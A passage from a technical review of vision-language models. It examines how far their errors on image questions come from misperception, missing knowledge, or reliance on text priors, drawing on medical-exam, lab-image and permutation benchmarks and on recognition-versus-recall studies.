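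A small gap on one exam is also weak evidence of a small gap on another. *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery*, a review of the field, reports results for two of the same models on 412 questions in the style of the exam American orthopaedic residents take. GPT-5 scored 79.8% on text-only questions and 71.6% on those with images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.2% and 74.2%. Gemini's gap is 13.0 points here, compared with 1.5 on the Japanese exam. Without residents' scores for each kind of question, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the image questions being harder.

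### Images that need no expertise

If a model fails on a picture that anyone can understand, missing specialist knowledge can't be the reason. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that need no specialist knowledge, 316 of them with images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and the researchers kept a set only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. They also kept only questions that some model had got wrong, so the benchmark exaggerates how often models fail on everyday images.

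Across 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers and miscounting for 23%. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the errors, but Gemini 4 Carbon put the perception share at almost the same level, 72%.

The 73% depends partly on how many questions have images. A perception error requires a picture, so the image questions, 58% of the total, produced at least 73% of the wrong answers, and the text questions produced at most 27%. The error rate on image questions is therefore about twice as high, or more:

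(73 / 58) / (27 / 42) ≈ 2.0

On the researchers' initial pool of questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (76%). The models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 83% on vision and 98% on the mathematical tasks. They answered a different set of questions, so only the order of the scores is comparable, but that order again suggests that the image questions aren't harder in themselves.

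Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high did little for its performance on vision tasks. Kelly and colleagues' strictest score requires a model to answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each. With more reasoning effort, this score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Shortened reasoning explains much of the loss on arithmetic screenshots, but it evidently doesn't explain this model's errors in counting mugs.

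Even so, the best models have improved a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 8 points lower on image questions than on text questions, while Claude Fable 5.1's was 46 points lower.

### Reading laboratory images

Biologists count things in images too, such as bacterial colonies on a plate. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, August 2026) includes this task in its benchmark of 161 questions about images that life scientists handle at work, among them protein gels, maps of circular DNA molecules and plots from flow cytometry, which measures cells one at a time. Answers are free text, so a model can't guess the right one from a list.

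Working scientists wrote the questions, and at least one other expert answered each without seeing the original answer. A question stayed in if the experts agreed or reached a consensus afterwards. This makes the answers trustworthy but leaves no separate human score to compare with the models' scores. The experts took 16 minutes per question on average, including the time to write a justification.

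The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 26.5% right when working directly from the image. A language model then assigned each failure a main cause. The figures are percentages of each model's failures.

| Main cause | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Range over ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting or mismeasuring | 41.8 | 36.8 | 28.2–41.8 |
| Reading the wrong value, label or feature | 14.2 | 16.9 | 12.9–26.3 |
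| Overlooking visible evidence | 15.6 | 17.6 | 12.0–20.7 |
| Misunderstanding the type of plot, tree or map | 14.2 | 14.0 | 14.0–21.8 |
| Faulty calculation | 6.4 | 10.3 | 3.8–10.7 |
| Wrong scientific rule or technique | 3.5 | 4.4 | 2.3–6.4 |
| Made-up finding | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0–4.3 |

Lau and colleagues add up the first four rows and conclude that 83–93% of failures occur while the model is reading or interpreting the image. But knowing how to read a flow cytometry plot is part of a biologist's expertise. If we count the fourth row as missing knowledge, along with wrong scientific rules, missing knowledge accounts for 18–28% of failures and the first three rows for 64–77%, so seeing is still the larger problem, but by a smaller margin.

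It is even harder to tell whether an individual mistake came from misreading the image or from faulty knowledge. Asked for the smallest named group on an evolutionary tree that contains both *Salmonella enterica* and the plague bacterium *Yersinia pestis*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered Enterobacteriaceae. The correct answer on the tree is the larger group Enterobacterales. Lau and colleagues think the model went by which names were close together on the page. However, biologists classified *Yersinia* in the Enterobacteriaceae until 2016, so the model could also have recalled the older classification.

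### Letting models zoom and measure

Lau and colleagues also let models write code to crop, enlarge and measure the images. Claude Opus 5 improved from 24.4% to 65.8%, Kimi K3 from 20.9% to 64.2% and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 26.5% to 60.7%. Only the much weaker GLM-4.6V dropped, from 10.8% to 7.0%.

A cropping tool doesn't supply biological knowledge, so the models must already have had most of the knowledge behind the extra correct answers. The researchers call the improvement a "perception gap" and the roughly 35% of tasks that the best model still failed an "interpretation gap". The second label seems premature, because a model can also misread an enlarged picture. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 49.1% in one coding program and 40.4% in another, so the size of the perception gap also depends on the software around the model. Models used between 10 and 432 times as many tokens with tools, and some of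 the improvement may come from this extra processing rather than the better view.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested newer models with similar tools and applied a stricter standard, counting a task as solved only if the model got it right in all three attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 103 of the 161 tasks (64%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 101 (63%). In the original test without tools, every model solved fewer than 17% of tasks by that standard. Both the tools and the newer models contribute to the difference, but the results don't show how much each contributes.

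Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but Kimi solved only 45% all three times. A model that doesn't know a fact rarely produces it in a free-text answer. Many of Kimi's failures therefore probably don't come from missing knowledge.

In one task, the model has to use the scale at the side of a gel to find the molecular weight of a faint protein spot. The spot is at about 48.7 kilodaltons, and its printed label, "22", is slightly higher up, at about 53. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and correctly answered 40–50. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times, drew grids and guide lines on it, and answered 50–70. Its method for reading the gel was correct, but it apparently measured from the label instead of the spot.

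The evaluation also includes models without native vision. These models must access the image indirectly, for instance by writing code that reports pixel values as text. The questions they solve show what measurement and stored knowledge can achieve without visual tokens.

### Replacing the image with a description

The most direct way to separate seeing from knowing is to take the image away and give the model an expert's description of it:

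loss from seeing = accuracy with the description − accuracy with the image

loss from knowing or reasoning = 100% − accuracy with the description

The result depends on how the expert describes the image. For the photograph of the Lyme disease rash, "a red ring that has spread outwards around a paler centre" leaves the model to make the diagnosis. If the expert writes "erythema migrans" instead, the description gives the model the diagnosis, so an error caused by missing medical knowledge will look like an error in reading the image.

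Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, came close to this test in 2023. They took 150 image questions from AMBOSS, a question bank for students preparing for the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), each with an expert's hint, typically a short paragraph describing the image. When they added the hint to the question and kept the image, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 60% to 84% on questions for the first part of the exam, from 64% to 86% for the second and from 66% to 88% for the third.

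In total, correct answers rose from 95 to 129. That requires at least 34 corrections, which conflicts with the paper's statement that hints corrected 22 of the 55 wrong answers. Either way, the improvement with hints probably overstates how many of the errors came from seeing. Experts wrote the hints to lead students towards the answer, so they point out which detail matters, and that would help even someone who had seen the picture perfectly.

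Health professionals also read GPT-4V's explanations for the 55 wrong answers. They found a misunderstood image in 42, faulty reasoning in 25 and invented information in 10. The numbers add up to more than 55 because some answers had more than one kind of error, and reading the image correctly wouldn't necessarily have fixed those. Giving each failure one main cause, as *VIALS* does, hides this overlap.

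Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *DISSECT*, ran a much larger experiment, with 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions at the level of the last four years of school. In one condition, experts wrote labels onto the image. In another, the model described the image itself and then answered from its own description, with the image removed. These are some of the chemistry scores:

| Model | Image alone | Own description, no image | Image with expert labels |
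|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 72.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.8 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 50.3 | 58.7 | 64.5 |

Expert labels raised GPT-5's score by 7.9 points, out of the 28.8 it was missing. For each of the three models, the labels removed 27% to 32% of the errors, so most remained. This looks very different from *VIALS*, where misreading is the main source of error. The material probably explains part of the difference, since school chemistry questions often need several steps of reasoning and many *VIALS* tasks consist of counting or measuring.

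The labels are an imperfect test. The model still had to read them from the image, so some of the remaining errors could be perceptual. Some labels also supplied knowledge needed to answer the question. For example, one question asks which chamber of the heart receives deoxygenated blood from the body. The expert's label names the right atrium and adds that it receives blood from the great veins, so a model could answer from the label without knowing anything about the heart.

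More surprisingly, InternVL3-8B gained 8.4 points when the image was replaced with the model's own description, which contained nothing it hadn't got from the image. When Kukreja and colleagues kept the image alongside the description, the model scored only 51.4%, and when they prompted it to reason step by step about the image, it scored 52.1%. They conclude that open models often extract the information they need from an image but fail to use it when the image is present. On this account, more than half of InternVL3-8B's gain from expert labels (8.4 of 14.2 points) reflects neither poor perception nor missing knowledge. GPT-5 gained just 0.8 points from its own description, so nearly all of its improvement with expert labels came from details it had missed or misread, or from knowledge the labels supplied.

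These results should be replicated before anyone relies on them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all gain exactly 0.8 points in chemistry from their own descriptions and exactly 3.4 from step-by-step prompting. Three unrelated models would rarely improve by identical amounts on 7,000 questions. The paper also reports testing 18 models, but its main results cover 17.

### Medical models

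Extra medical training doesn't reliably help. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) compared specialised and general models on 1,000 questions about scans, heart traces and tissue samples. The general model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 64.2%, while the medical model MedGemma-4B scored 27.0%. The larger MedGemma-27B scored 57.1%, still below the much smaller general model.

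However, three quarters of the questions are traps, such as those that assume something false about the image. MedGemma-4B handled only 2.4% of the false assumptions correctly, compared with 74.8% for Qwen3-VL-4B. On the 250 ordinary questions, their scores were much closer, at 51.2% and 64.8%. The two models also have different backbones, so their scores don't isolate the effect of medical training. Li and colleagues provide better evidence of that effect. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and more than doubled its score on medical image questions.

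## How often do models answer from the text and ignore the image?

VLMs can answer many image questions without the image. On three benchmarks of expert questions, leading models from 2025 got between 32% and 50% right without the images, and between 62% and 81% with them. But a model that can answer without an image may still use it when it's provided. How much the images help depends heavily on how much of the answer can be inferred from the wording.

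### How a text prior helps and misleads

A question might describe a hiker from an area full of ticks who has a ring-shaped rash, and ask for a diagnosis from a photograph. The text alone makes Lyme disease the VLM's likely answer. If the photograph shows Lyme disease, the model can be right without using the image. If it shows ringworm, a fungal infection that also forms rings, relying on the text leads to the wrong answer.

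A model that weighed both sources properly would follow Bayes' rule:

final odds = odds from the text × strength of the visual evidence

A model can use the image and still give the answer that the text suggested. Suppose the text makes Lyme disease nine times as likely as ringworm, but the photograph shows ringworm. If the model gets only enough detail from the photograph to favour ringworm by 4 to 1, Lyme disease is still ahead by 9 to 4. Ringworm becomes the more likely answer only if the visual evidence is clearer, say 20 to 1.

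Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, measure how far an image shifts a model's expectations:

visual information gain = loss on the answer without the image − loss on the answer with it

The loss is an average over the answer's words, and a blurred picture replaces the missing image. For the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", a matching photograph gave LLaVA-1.5 a gain of 0.92, a cat of the wrong colour gave 0.41, and a dog gave −0.52. The negative figure is a good sign, because the dog made "white cat" a less likely answer. But Lee and Hwang measured this before visual instruction tuning, so it doesn't show how a finished VLM balances text and image.

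### Early tests with GPT-4V

Nakao, Miki and colleagues (2024), in *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, gave GPT-4V 108 questions with their images and again without them. It scored 68% with the images and 72% without (P = .36). Hirano, Hanaoka and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo*, tested both models on 139 questions from a Japanese radiology board exam. The model with vision scored 45% and the text-only model 41% (P = .44). These were separate models, so differences other than access to the images could have affected the result.

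| | Licensing exam | Radiology exam |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 66 | 46 |
| Right only with images | 7 | 16 |
| Right only without images | 12 | 11 |
| Wrong both ways | 23 | 66 |

A P value of .36 means that if images helped and harmed equally often, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 12 would occur by chance 36% of the time. It doesn't show that the models ignored the images. The sample is also small. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the images runs from a 12-point drop to a 3-point gain on the licensing exam, and from a 4-point drop to an 11-point gain on the radiology exam.

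The 19 changed answers on the licensing exam don't prove that GPT-4V used the images either. Nakao and colleagues asked each question once per condition, and a chatbot can change its answer when asked the same thing twice. A doctor reviewed the seven questions that GPT-4V got right only with images, and found that it had interpreted the image correctly and relied on it in just two. Repeating each condition several times would have shown how many answers change by chance.

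One of the radiology questions, about a 12-year-old girl with headaches and nausea, shows how expectations based on the text can lead to a wrong answer. From the text, GPT-4 Turbo judged tuberous sclerosis the most probable diagnosis, and one radiologist rated its reasoning as excellent. However, the scans pointed to von Hippel-Lindau disease. The version with vision also chose the wrong diagnosis and badly misdescribed the scans.

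Images did help in a third study. *Performance of GPT-4V in Answering the Japanese Otolaryngology Board Certification Examination Questions* (Noda, Ueno and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4V got 41.3% of 46 image questions right with the images and 30.4% without them (P = .02), a difference of five questions. Translating the questions and adding a prompt made a larger difference. When the researchers entered the image questions in Japanese with no further instructions, GPT-4V mostly gave no answer and scored 3.7%. It scored 41.3% after they translated the questions into English and added a prompt.

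### The same test on newer models

Xun and colleagues tested 20 VLMs on 2,579 questions from their set of Japanese licensing exams, with and without the images. Models in the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families clearly use images, since they got 22% to 28% of the questions right only with the image and less than 6% right only without it.

On the physicians' exam, however, which GPT-4V took, images added only 5.7 points on average to the six proprietary models' scores. They added 27.3 points on the exam for radiological technologists, 31.6 for pharmacists and 39.8 for public health nurses, though the last figure seems to rest on only 36 questions. Physicians' questions often come with scans, and the patient's history in the text can reveal the diagnosis. The proprietary models answered 68.1% of questions about scans correctly with the scans removed. On charts, tables and chemical structures, where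 the text usually asks about the contents without describing them, images added between 24 and 38 points. GPT-4V's result in 2023 was therefore probably due partly to the choice of exam and partly to the model's weakness at interpreting images.

Models trained for medicine gained almost nothing from images. Hulu-Med 4B had an image benefit of 0.3 points, although removing the images changed whether it was right on 16.3% of the questions. Xun and colleagues suspect that these changes have little to do with the images, because the medical models scored no better than chance when the answer options were images.

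In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested leading general models on MMMU-Pro, on medical exam questions (MedXpertQA-MM) and on microscope images (MicroVQA). Each cell gives accuracy with the images, then without them.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0 / 47.9 | 68.0 / 49.6 | 81.0 / 44.6 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5 / 43.9 | 65.9 / 49.2 | 77.8 / 37.9 |
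| MicroVQA | 61.5 / 43.8 | 63.5 / 44.9 | 68.8 / 32.1 |

Across four models and six benchmarks, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This overstates how much they can answer from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 kept 63% of its accuracy on MMMU-Pro, which Asadi and colleagues ran with four options per question. Random guessing would score 25% on that version, and subtracting 25 percentage points from its scores with and without images lowers the share to 45%. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them would also keep 63%.

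Gemini 3 Pro has the best score with images and the worst without them on all three tests. It may depend less on the text than the other two, or it may decline more often to answer when the image is missing. Refusals can badly distort this kind of test. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), clinicians selected 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that they agreed required the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and, without them, still beat the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. Judged by the image benefit alone, GPT-4o would appear to use images exceptionally well because of those refusals.

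### Describing images that aren't there

Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images that they never supplied. Instead of refusing, leading models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When repeatedly asked to diagnose non-existent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings. If a hospital's software failed to attach a photograph, the hospital could still receive a diagnosis.

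The wording of the test also matters. In 23 of 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that the model picks up on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it had a picture. It could also become more cautious when told to guess. Either way, tests that tell the model the image is missing, as Hirano and colleagues' did, may underestimate what it can get from the text.

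### Swapping images between questions

A question that mentions a picture but comes without one is an odd input, and models may respond to it unpredictably. A permutation test avoids this by giving the model a picture from a different question. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, measure accuracy in four conditions, where f is the model and a prime marks something taken from another question:

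- normal: f(image, question)
- text only: f(image′, question)
- image only: f(image, question′)
- random: f(image′, question′)

The correct answer and the options stay those of the original item. Subtracting the random score from the text-only score shows how much the question gives away, and subtracting it from the image-only score does the same for the picture. These are results for four of the 23 benchmarks, from a majority vote of three Cambrian-1 models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters:

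| Benchmark | Normal | Text only | Image only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| MMBench, Chinese version | 80 | 34 | 70 | 28 |

Models scored only 7 points higher on MMMU with the right picture than with an unrelated one, compared with 34 points higher on POPE. Madaan and colleagues found just four benchmarks (POPE, MME, COCO and V*) on which the models needed both the right picture and the right question. On every benchmark of general or expert knowledge except MME, the models scored well above chance from the question alone.

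The image-only scores need careful interpretation because the model still sees the original options. In one example, the picture shows two creatures living together, the swapped question asks where the giraffe is, and the options are "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". The model chooses "symbiotic", which counts as correct. The options make the original question easy to guess, so a high image-only score is weak evidence that a model would ignore a sensible question.

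Models newer than Cambrian-1 (2024) show similar patterns. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 32% normally, 16% with an unrelated picture, 14% with an unrelated question and 6% with both replaced.

Replacing the image with an unrelated one tests whether a model can answer correctly without the right image, but not how it responds when the image contradicts the text. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) includes a more direct test, which replaces an X-ray with one that has the opposite label and counts how often the model's answer flips. A text-only model's answer never flips, because its input stays the same.

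In that study, the stronger text-only control beat two multimodal models on the same questions, LLaVA-Med-7B by 4.6 points and Mistral-Small-4-119B by 10.1. Three other multimodal models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, scored higher than the control. When asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, the control answered yes 92.6% of the time, which gives high accuracy if most of the findings are present. The study therefore also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, which is 50% for a model that always answers yes.

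### Filtering out questions that don't need the image

Benchmark designers have tried to remove questions that a model can answer from the text alone. For MMStar, the researchers gave eight language models the candidate questions without images and dropped any that more than two models answered correctly. People then checked the remaining questions and kept 1,500. For MMMU-Pro, Yue, Zheng and colleagues had four language models attempt each MMMU question ten times without the image, and dropped the question if at least three models were right more than five times. They also raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, which makes guessing and elimination harder.

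Repeated attempts protect well against lucky guesses. A model choosing at random among four options would get more than five of ten attempts right only about 2% of the time. However, the filter can miss questions that stronger models could answer without the images. GPT-5.1, which is newer than the four models used to build MMMU-Pro, correctly answered 48% of the benchmark's questions without images in the four-option version. Some of those correct answers are luck, and newer models may also have seen the questions in training.

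Asadi and colleagues propose refiltering benchmarks for each new comparison, dropping every question that any of the models under test answers correctly without the image. With their three models, this left 25% of MMMU-Pro, 26% of MedXpertQA-MM and 23% of MicroVQA. Much of the reduction could be due to luck, since one correct guess by any model removes a question. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the questions, so the filter would discard more than half of a benchmark even if every question required the image.

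Another possibility is to remove the answer options, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) did for 648 MMMU questions in *Understanding the Role of LLMs in Multimodal Evaluation Benchmarks*. With options, InternVL2-76B lost 15.1% of its score when the images were removed. Without options it lost 59.5%, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that vision matters more for open-ended questions. But removing the options had already lowered the model's score with images from 72.5% to 17.1%, so the loss in points was about the same (10.9 with options and 10.2 without). The options had mainly added correct answers that didn't depend on the image.

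### Do VLM scores follow the backbone?

If models rely on text, a VLM's score should depend on the language model inside it. In *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the average scores of 17 VLMs on eight multimodal benchmarks with the average scores of their backbone language models on eight text benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. On the fitted line, however, a backbone that scored 10 points higher on text corresponded to a VLM that scored only 2.3 points higher.

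A company with a good language model may also have better image data, which could produce the same correlation. To control for this, Li, Wang and colleagues trained more than 150 VLMs on 34 backbones with a single recipe. They fitted the formula

accuracy = A × S + (B₀ − B₁ × S) × ln D + P₀

where S is the backbone's text score, D is the amount of multimodal training data, and the other letters are constants. The minus sign means that stronger backbones gain less from extra data. At a fixed amount of data, a fit to backbones of up to 8 billion parameters predicted the accuracy of VLMs built on two 72-billion-parameter backbones to within 2 points.

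The backbone therefore has its own effect on accuracy, but this doesn't show that models ignore images. A stronger backbone could be better at guessing from the text or better at reasoning about the image. Both probably contribute, because the multimodal average includes MMMU and AI2D, where the permutation test showed that models can answer many questions from the text alone. Repeating the analysis on image benefit instead of accuracy would help separate the two.

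A weak backbone could also hold a VLM back by lacking knowledge. Jiang and colleagues rewrote image questions as text questions that name the thing in the picture, and attributed up to half of the errors on some benchmarks to missing knowledge. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages raised accuracy by 36 points on average. This gain probably overstates the role of knowledge, because they used the text questions to search for the passages, and a passage about the right building or person can also tell the model what the picture shows.

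### Training with the images withheld

Withholding the images during training as well as testing shows how much a model can learn from the wording of image questions. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this "blind visual instruction tuning" in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They present it as a way both to help a language model adapt to images and to probe how models "hack" visual tasks through language.

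In an extreme example, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without any X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This doesn't show that the model has a radiologist's skill, because the public training set has about 573,000 questions, which gave it many examples of the benchmark's wording patterns. A VLM trained on the same questions with the X-rays attached could learn the same shortcuts.

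Pretraining on text can also help models use images. Han and colleagues found that pretraining on code, mathematics and academic writing improved later performance on visual reasoning with three different vision encoders. Removing reasoning examples from visual instruction tuning did little harm, while removing perception examples hurt performance on reading and general image questions much more. They conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from language pretraining. The comparison between removals is uneven because there were 1.8 million perception examples to remove and only 0.6 million reasoning examples, but the encoder results also support their conclusion.

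### Do text priors widen the gap or hide it?

Text priors can do both. Suppose a model reads a share r of the images correctly and has the knowledge to answer once it has done so. When it misreads an image, the text still gives it the right answer with probability g. When it reads one correctly, its text prior overrides what it saw with probability h. Then

accuracy = r × (1 − h) + (1 − r) × g

If a model reads the image correctly on 60% of questions (r = 60%), its prior never overrides a correct reading (h = 0), and it guesses among four options on the rest (g = 25%), it scores 70%. If the wording of the questions gives enough away to raise g to 60%, the score rises to 84%, even though the model reads images no better. If the prior also overrides 10% of the model's correct readings, the score drops to 78%.

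The Japanese exams show how high scores on image questions can hide poor perception. GPT-5 scores similarly on text-only and image questions in both the physicians' exam (97.9% and 92.3%) and the public health nurses' exam (93.3% and 94.4%). But including the images raises proprietary models' scores by only 5.7 points on the physicians' exam, compared with 39.8 on the nurses' exam. A model with quite poor perception could therefore do well on the physicians' exam but would do badly on the nurses' exam.

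There is less evidence for the widening effect, partly because tests that remove the image can't detect it. A model whose prior overrides the image gives the same wrong answer with or without it, which looks the same as lacking the knowledge to answer. In the filtered version of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with images on the questions that all three models had missed without them, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. That score may reflect misleading wording, which would produce a result like this, but the filter also selects questions that are hard for other reasons. Swapping in images with the opposite label would be a clearer test.

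## Why can a model know a fact by name and miss it from a picture?

To answer a factual question about a photograph, a VLM has to recognise what the photograph shows and then recall the fact. Older VLMs often fail at recall even when they recognise the subject and can answer the same question when given its name. One explanation is that they recognise the subject only after the backbone layers that look up facts. The direct evidence is mixed and comes from a handful of models. In newer models that reason before answering, recognition seems to be a bigger obstacle than recall.

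### Recognition and recall

Researchers call a factual question about a picture a "two-hop" question. With the photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier, the first hop is identifying the glacier from the pixels, and the second is recalling that it is in Argentina.

Suppose a VLM sees 100 photographs and recognises what 60 of them show. When the questions name the things instead, it answers 80% correctly, both for the 60 it recognises and for the other 40. If it always fails when it doesn't recognise the thing, it can't score above 60% from the photographs even with perfect knowledge. With the knowledge it has, it should score 48%:

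0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48

Now suppose it actually scores 36%. Its total loss compared with the named questions is 44 points, which has two parts:

80 − 36 = (80 − 48) + (48 − 36) = 32 + 12

Failed recognition lowers the score by 32 points and failed recall lowers it by 12. To measure recall alone, we count only the 60 photographs that the model recognised. It answers 36 of these correctly from the picture (60%) and 48 when given the name (80%), so the recall gap among these is 20 points. The named score must come from the same 60 things, because models tend to recognise famous things and to answer questions about them more accurately.

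Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSimpleQA*, pair 500 image questions with text versions that supply what the image shows. They judge the visual part of a model by its relative degradation:

relative degradation = (text score − image score) / text score

In the example, this is 44 / 80, or 55%. The measure attributes the whole loss to vision, although more than a quarter of it (12 of 44 points) came after correct recognition. A benchmark that gives one accuracy per model, like *WikiVQABench* (Shbita, Li and Gentile, 2026), can't separate the steps.

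Real models can also score above the ceiling. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on ViQuAE, a set of factual questions about pictured things. The model could name only 41.6% of the things but correctly answered 55.9% of the factual questions about the same images. The wording of a question can help identify the thing, and sometimes partial recognition is enough. For example, a model can guess that an athlete in a French national team uniform speaks French without knowing who the athlete is (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024, *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*).

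### Facts lost after recognition

Cohen and colleagues built a dataset called PopVQA from 15,395 images of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, with at least two questions about each subject. They asked each VLM to name the subjects, discarded those it got wrong, and asked about the rest by name and by picture. Accuracy was lower with pictures by 16 to 18 points for three LLaVA models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 12 points for a LLaVA model with 34 billion, and 4 points for Qwen2-VL. When the question asked for someone's spouse or parent, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture, so the models had evidently recognised the person but failed to recall the relative.

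Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) used a stricter filter in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* They kept a question only if the VLM could name the pictured thing and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions that the VLM could answer from a meaningless image. On the remaining questions, seven VLMs from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families averaged 84.7% by name and 42.1% from the picture. The filter favours the named version because it keeps only questions that a model has already answered correctly by name, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 43 points.

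The same study included sums in which a picture of a handwritten digit replaced one of the numbers. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 31.3%, although the models could read the digits and do the sums. The problem therefore isn't limited to encyclopaedic facts. All the models had to answer without writing out any working.

Another approach is to control what the model learns. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* describes training models on invented people, through either pictures or text, and testing them in the other form. The facts carried over, but the models recalled them significantly less well than when tested in the form used for training.

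### Fourteen models tested by name and by picture

Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 VLMs with between 7 and 124 billion parameters. They took images from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 questions about what the images showed. Each VLM went through the pool until it had answered 1,000 questions about things it recognised. The backbones of nine VLMs answered the named questions, while the five native models answered both versions themselves. The last three columns show the results when the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning before the answer.

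| VLM | Named | Shown | Gap | Named, with reasoning | Shown, with reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 18 | 46 | 28 | 18 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 41 | 24 | 17 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 16 | 45 | 37 | 8 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 12 | 72 | 71 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 11 | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 5 | 45 | 48 | −3 |
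| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36 | 31 | 5 | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| GPT-4o (native) | 77 | 73 | 4 | 79 | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick (native) | 75 | 71 | 4 | 79 | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash (native) | 66 | 63 | 3 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 2 | 35 | 43 | −8 |
| Gemma-3-12B (native) | 40 | 40 | 0 | 41 | 46 | −5 |
| Gemma-3-27B (native) | 46 | 46 | 0 | 53 | 57 | −4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | −4 | 52 | 56 | −4 |

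Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models scored lower when given a picture than when given a name. The gaps here are in percentage points, but Venhoff and colleagues report them as a share of the score with names, so LLaVA-MORE's fall from 41% to 23% appears in their paper as a 43.9% loss. Each model answered a different set of questions, depending on what it could recognise, so scores can be compared within a row but not between rows.

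The LLaVA models lost the most. Pixtral-Large, the largest model with a separate backbone, dropped 12 points, so size alone doesn't prevent the loss. The native models lost 0 to 4 points, and the margin of error with 1,000 questions is roughly 4 points if we treat the two scores as independent. Qwen2.5-VL did about as well as the native models despite its separate backbone, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to its training on more than 4 trillion tokens of multimodal data.

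### The "too late" explanation

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Earlier research on text-only models found that MLPs in the early layers play a large role in retrieving facts about a named thing. When a question contains the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", these early layers can retrieve "Argentina".

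According to Venhoff and colleagues, LLaVA-style models don't identify what a picture shows until the middle layers. Information passes through the layers in one direction, so by then it has already passed the MLPs that would have retrieved the fact. They tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE-8B, which have large gaps, and on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which have small gaps or none.

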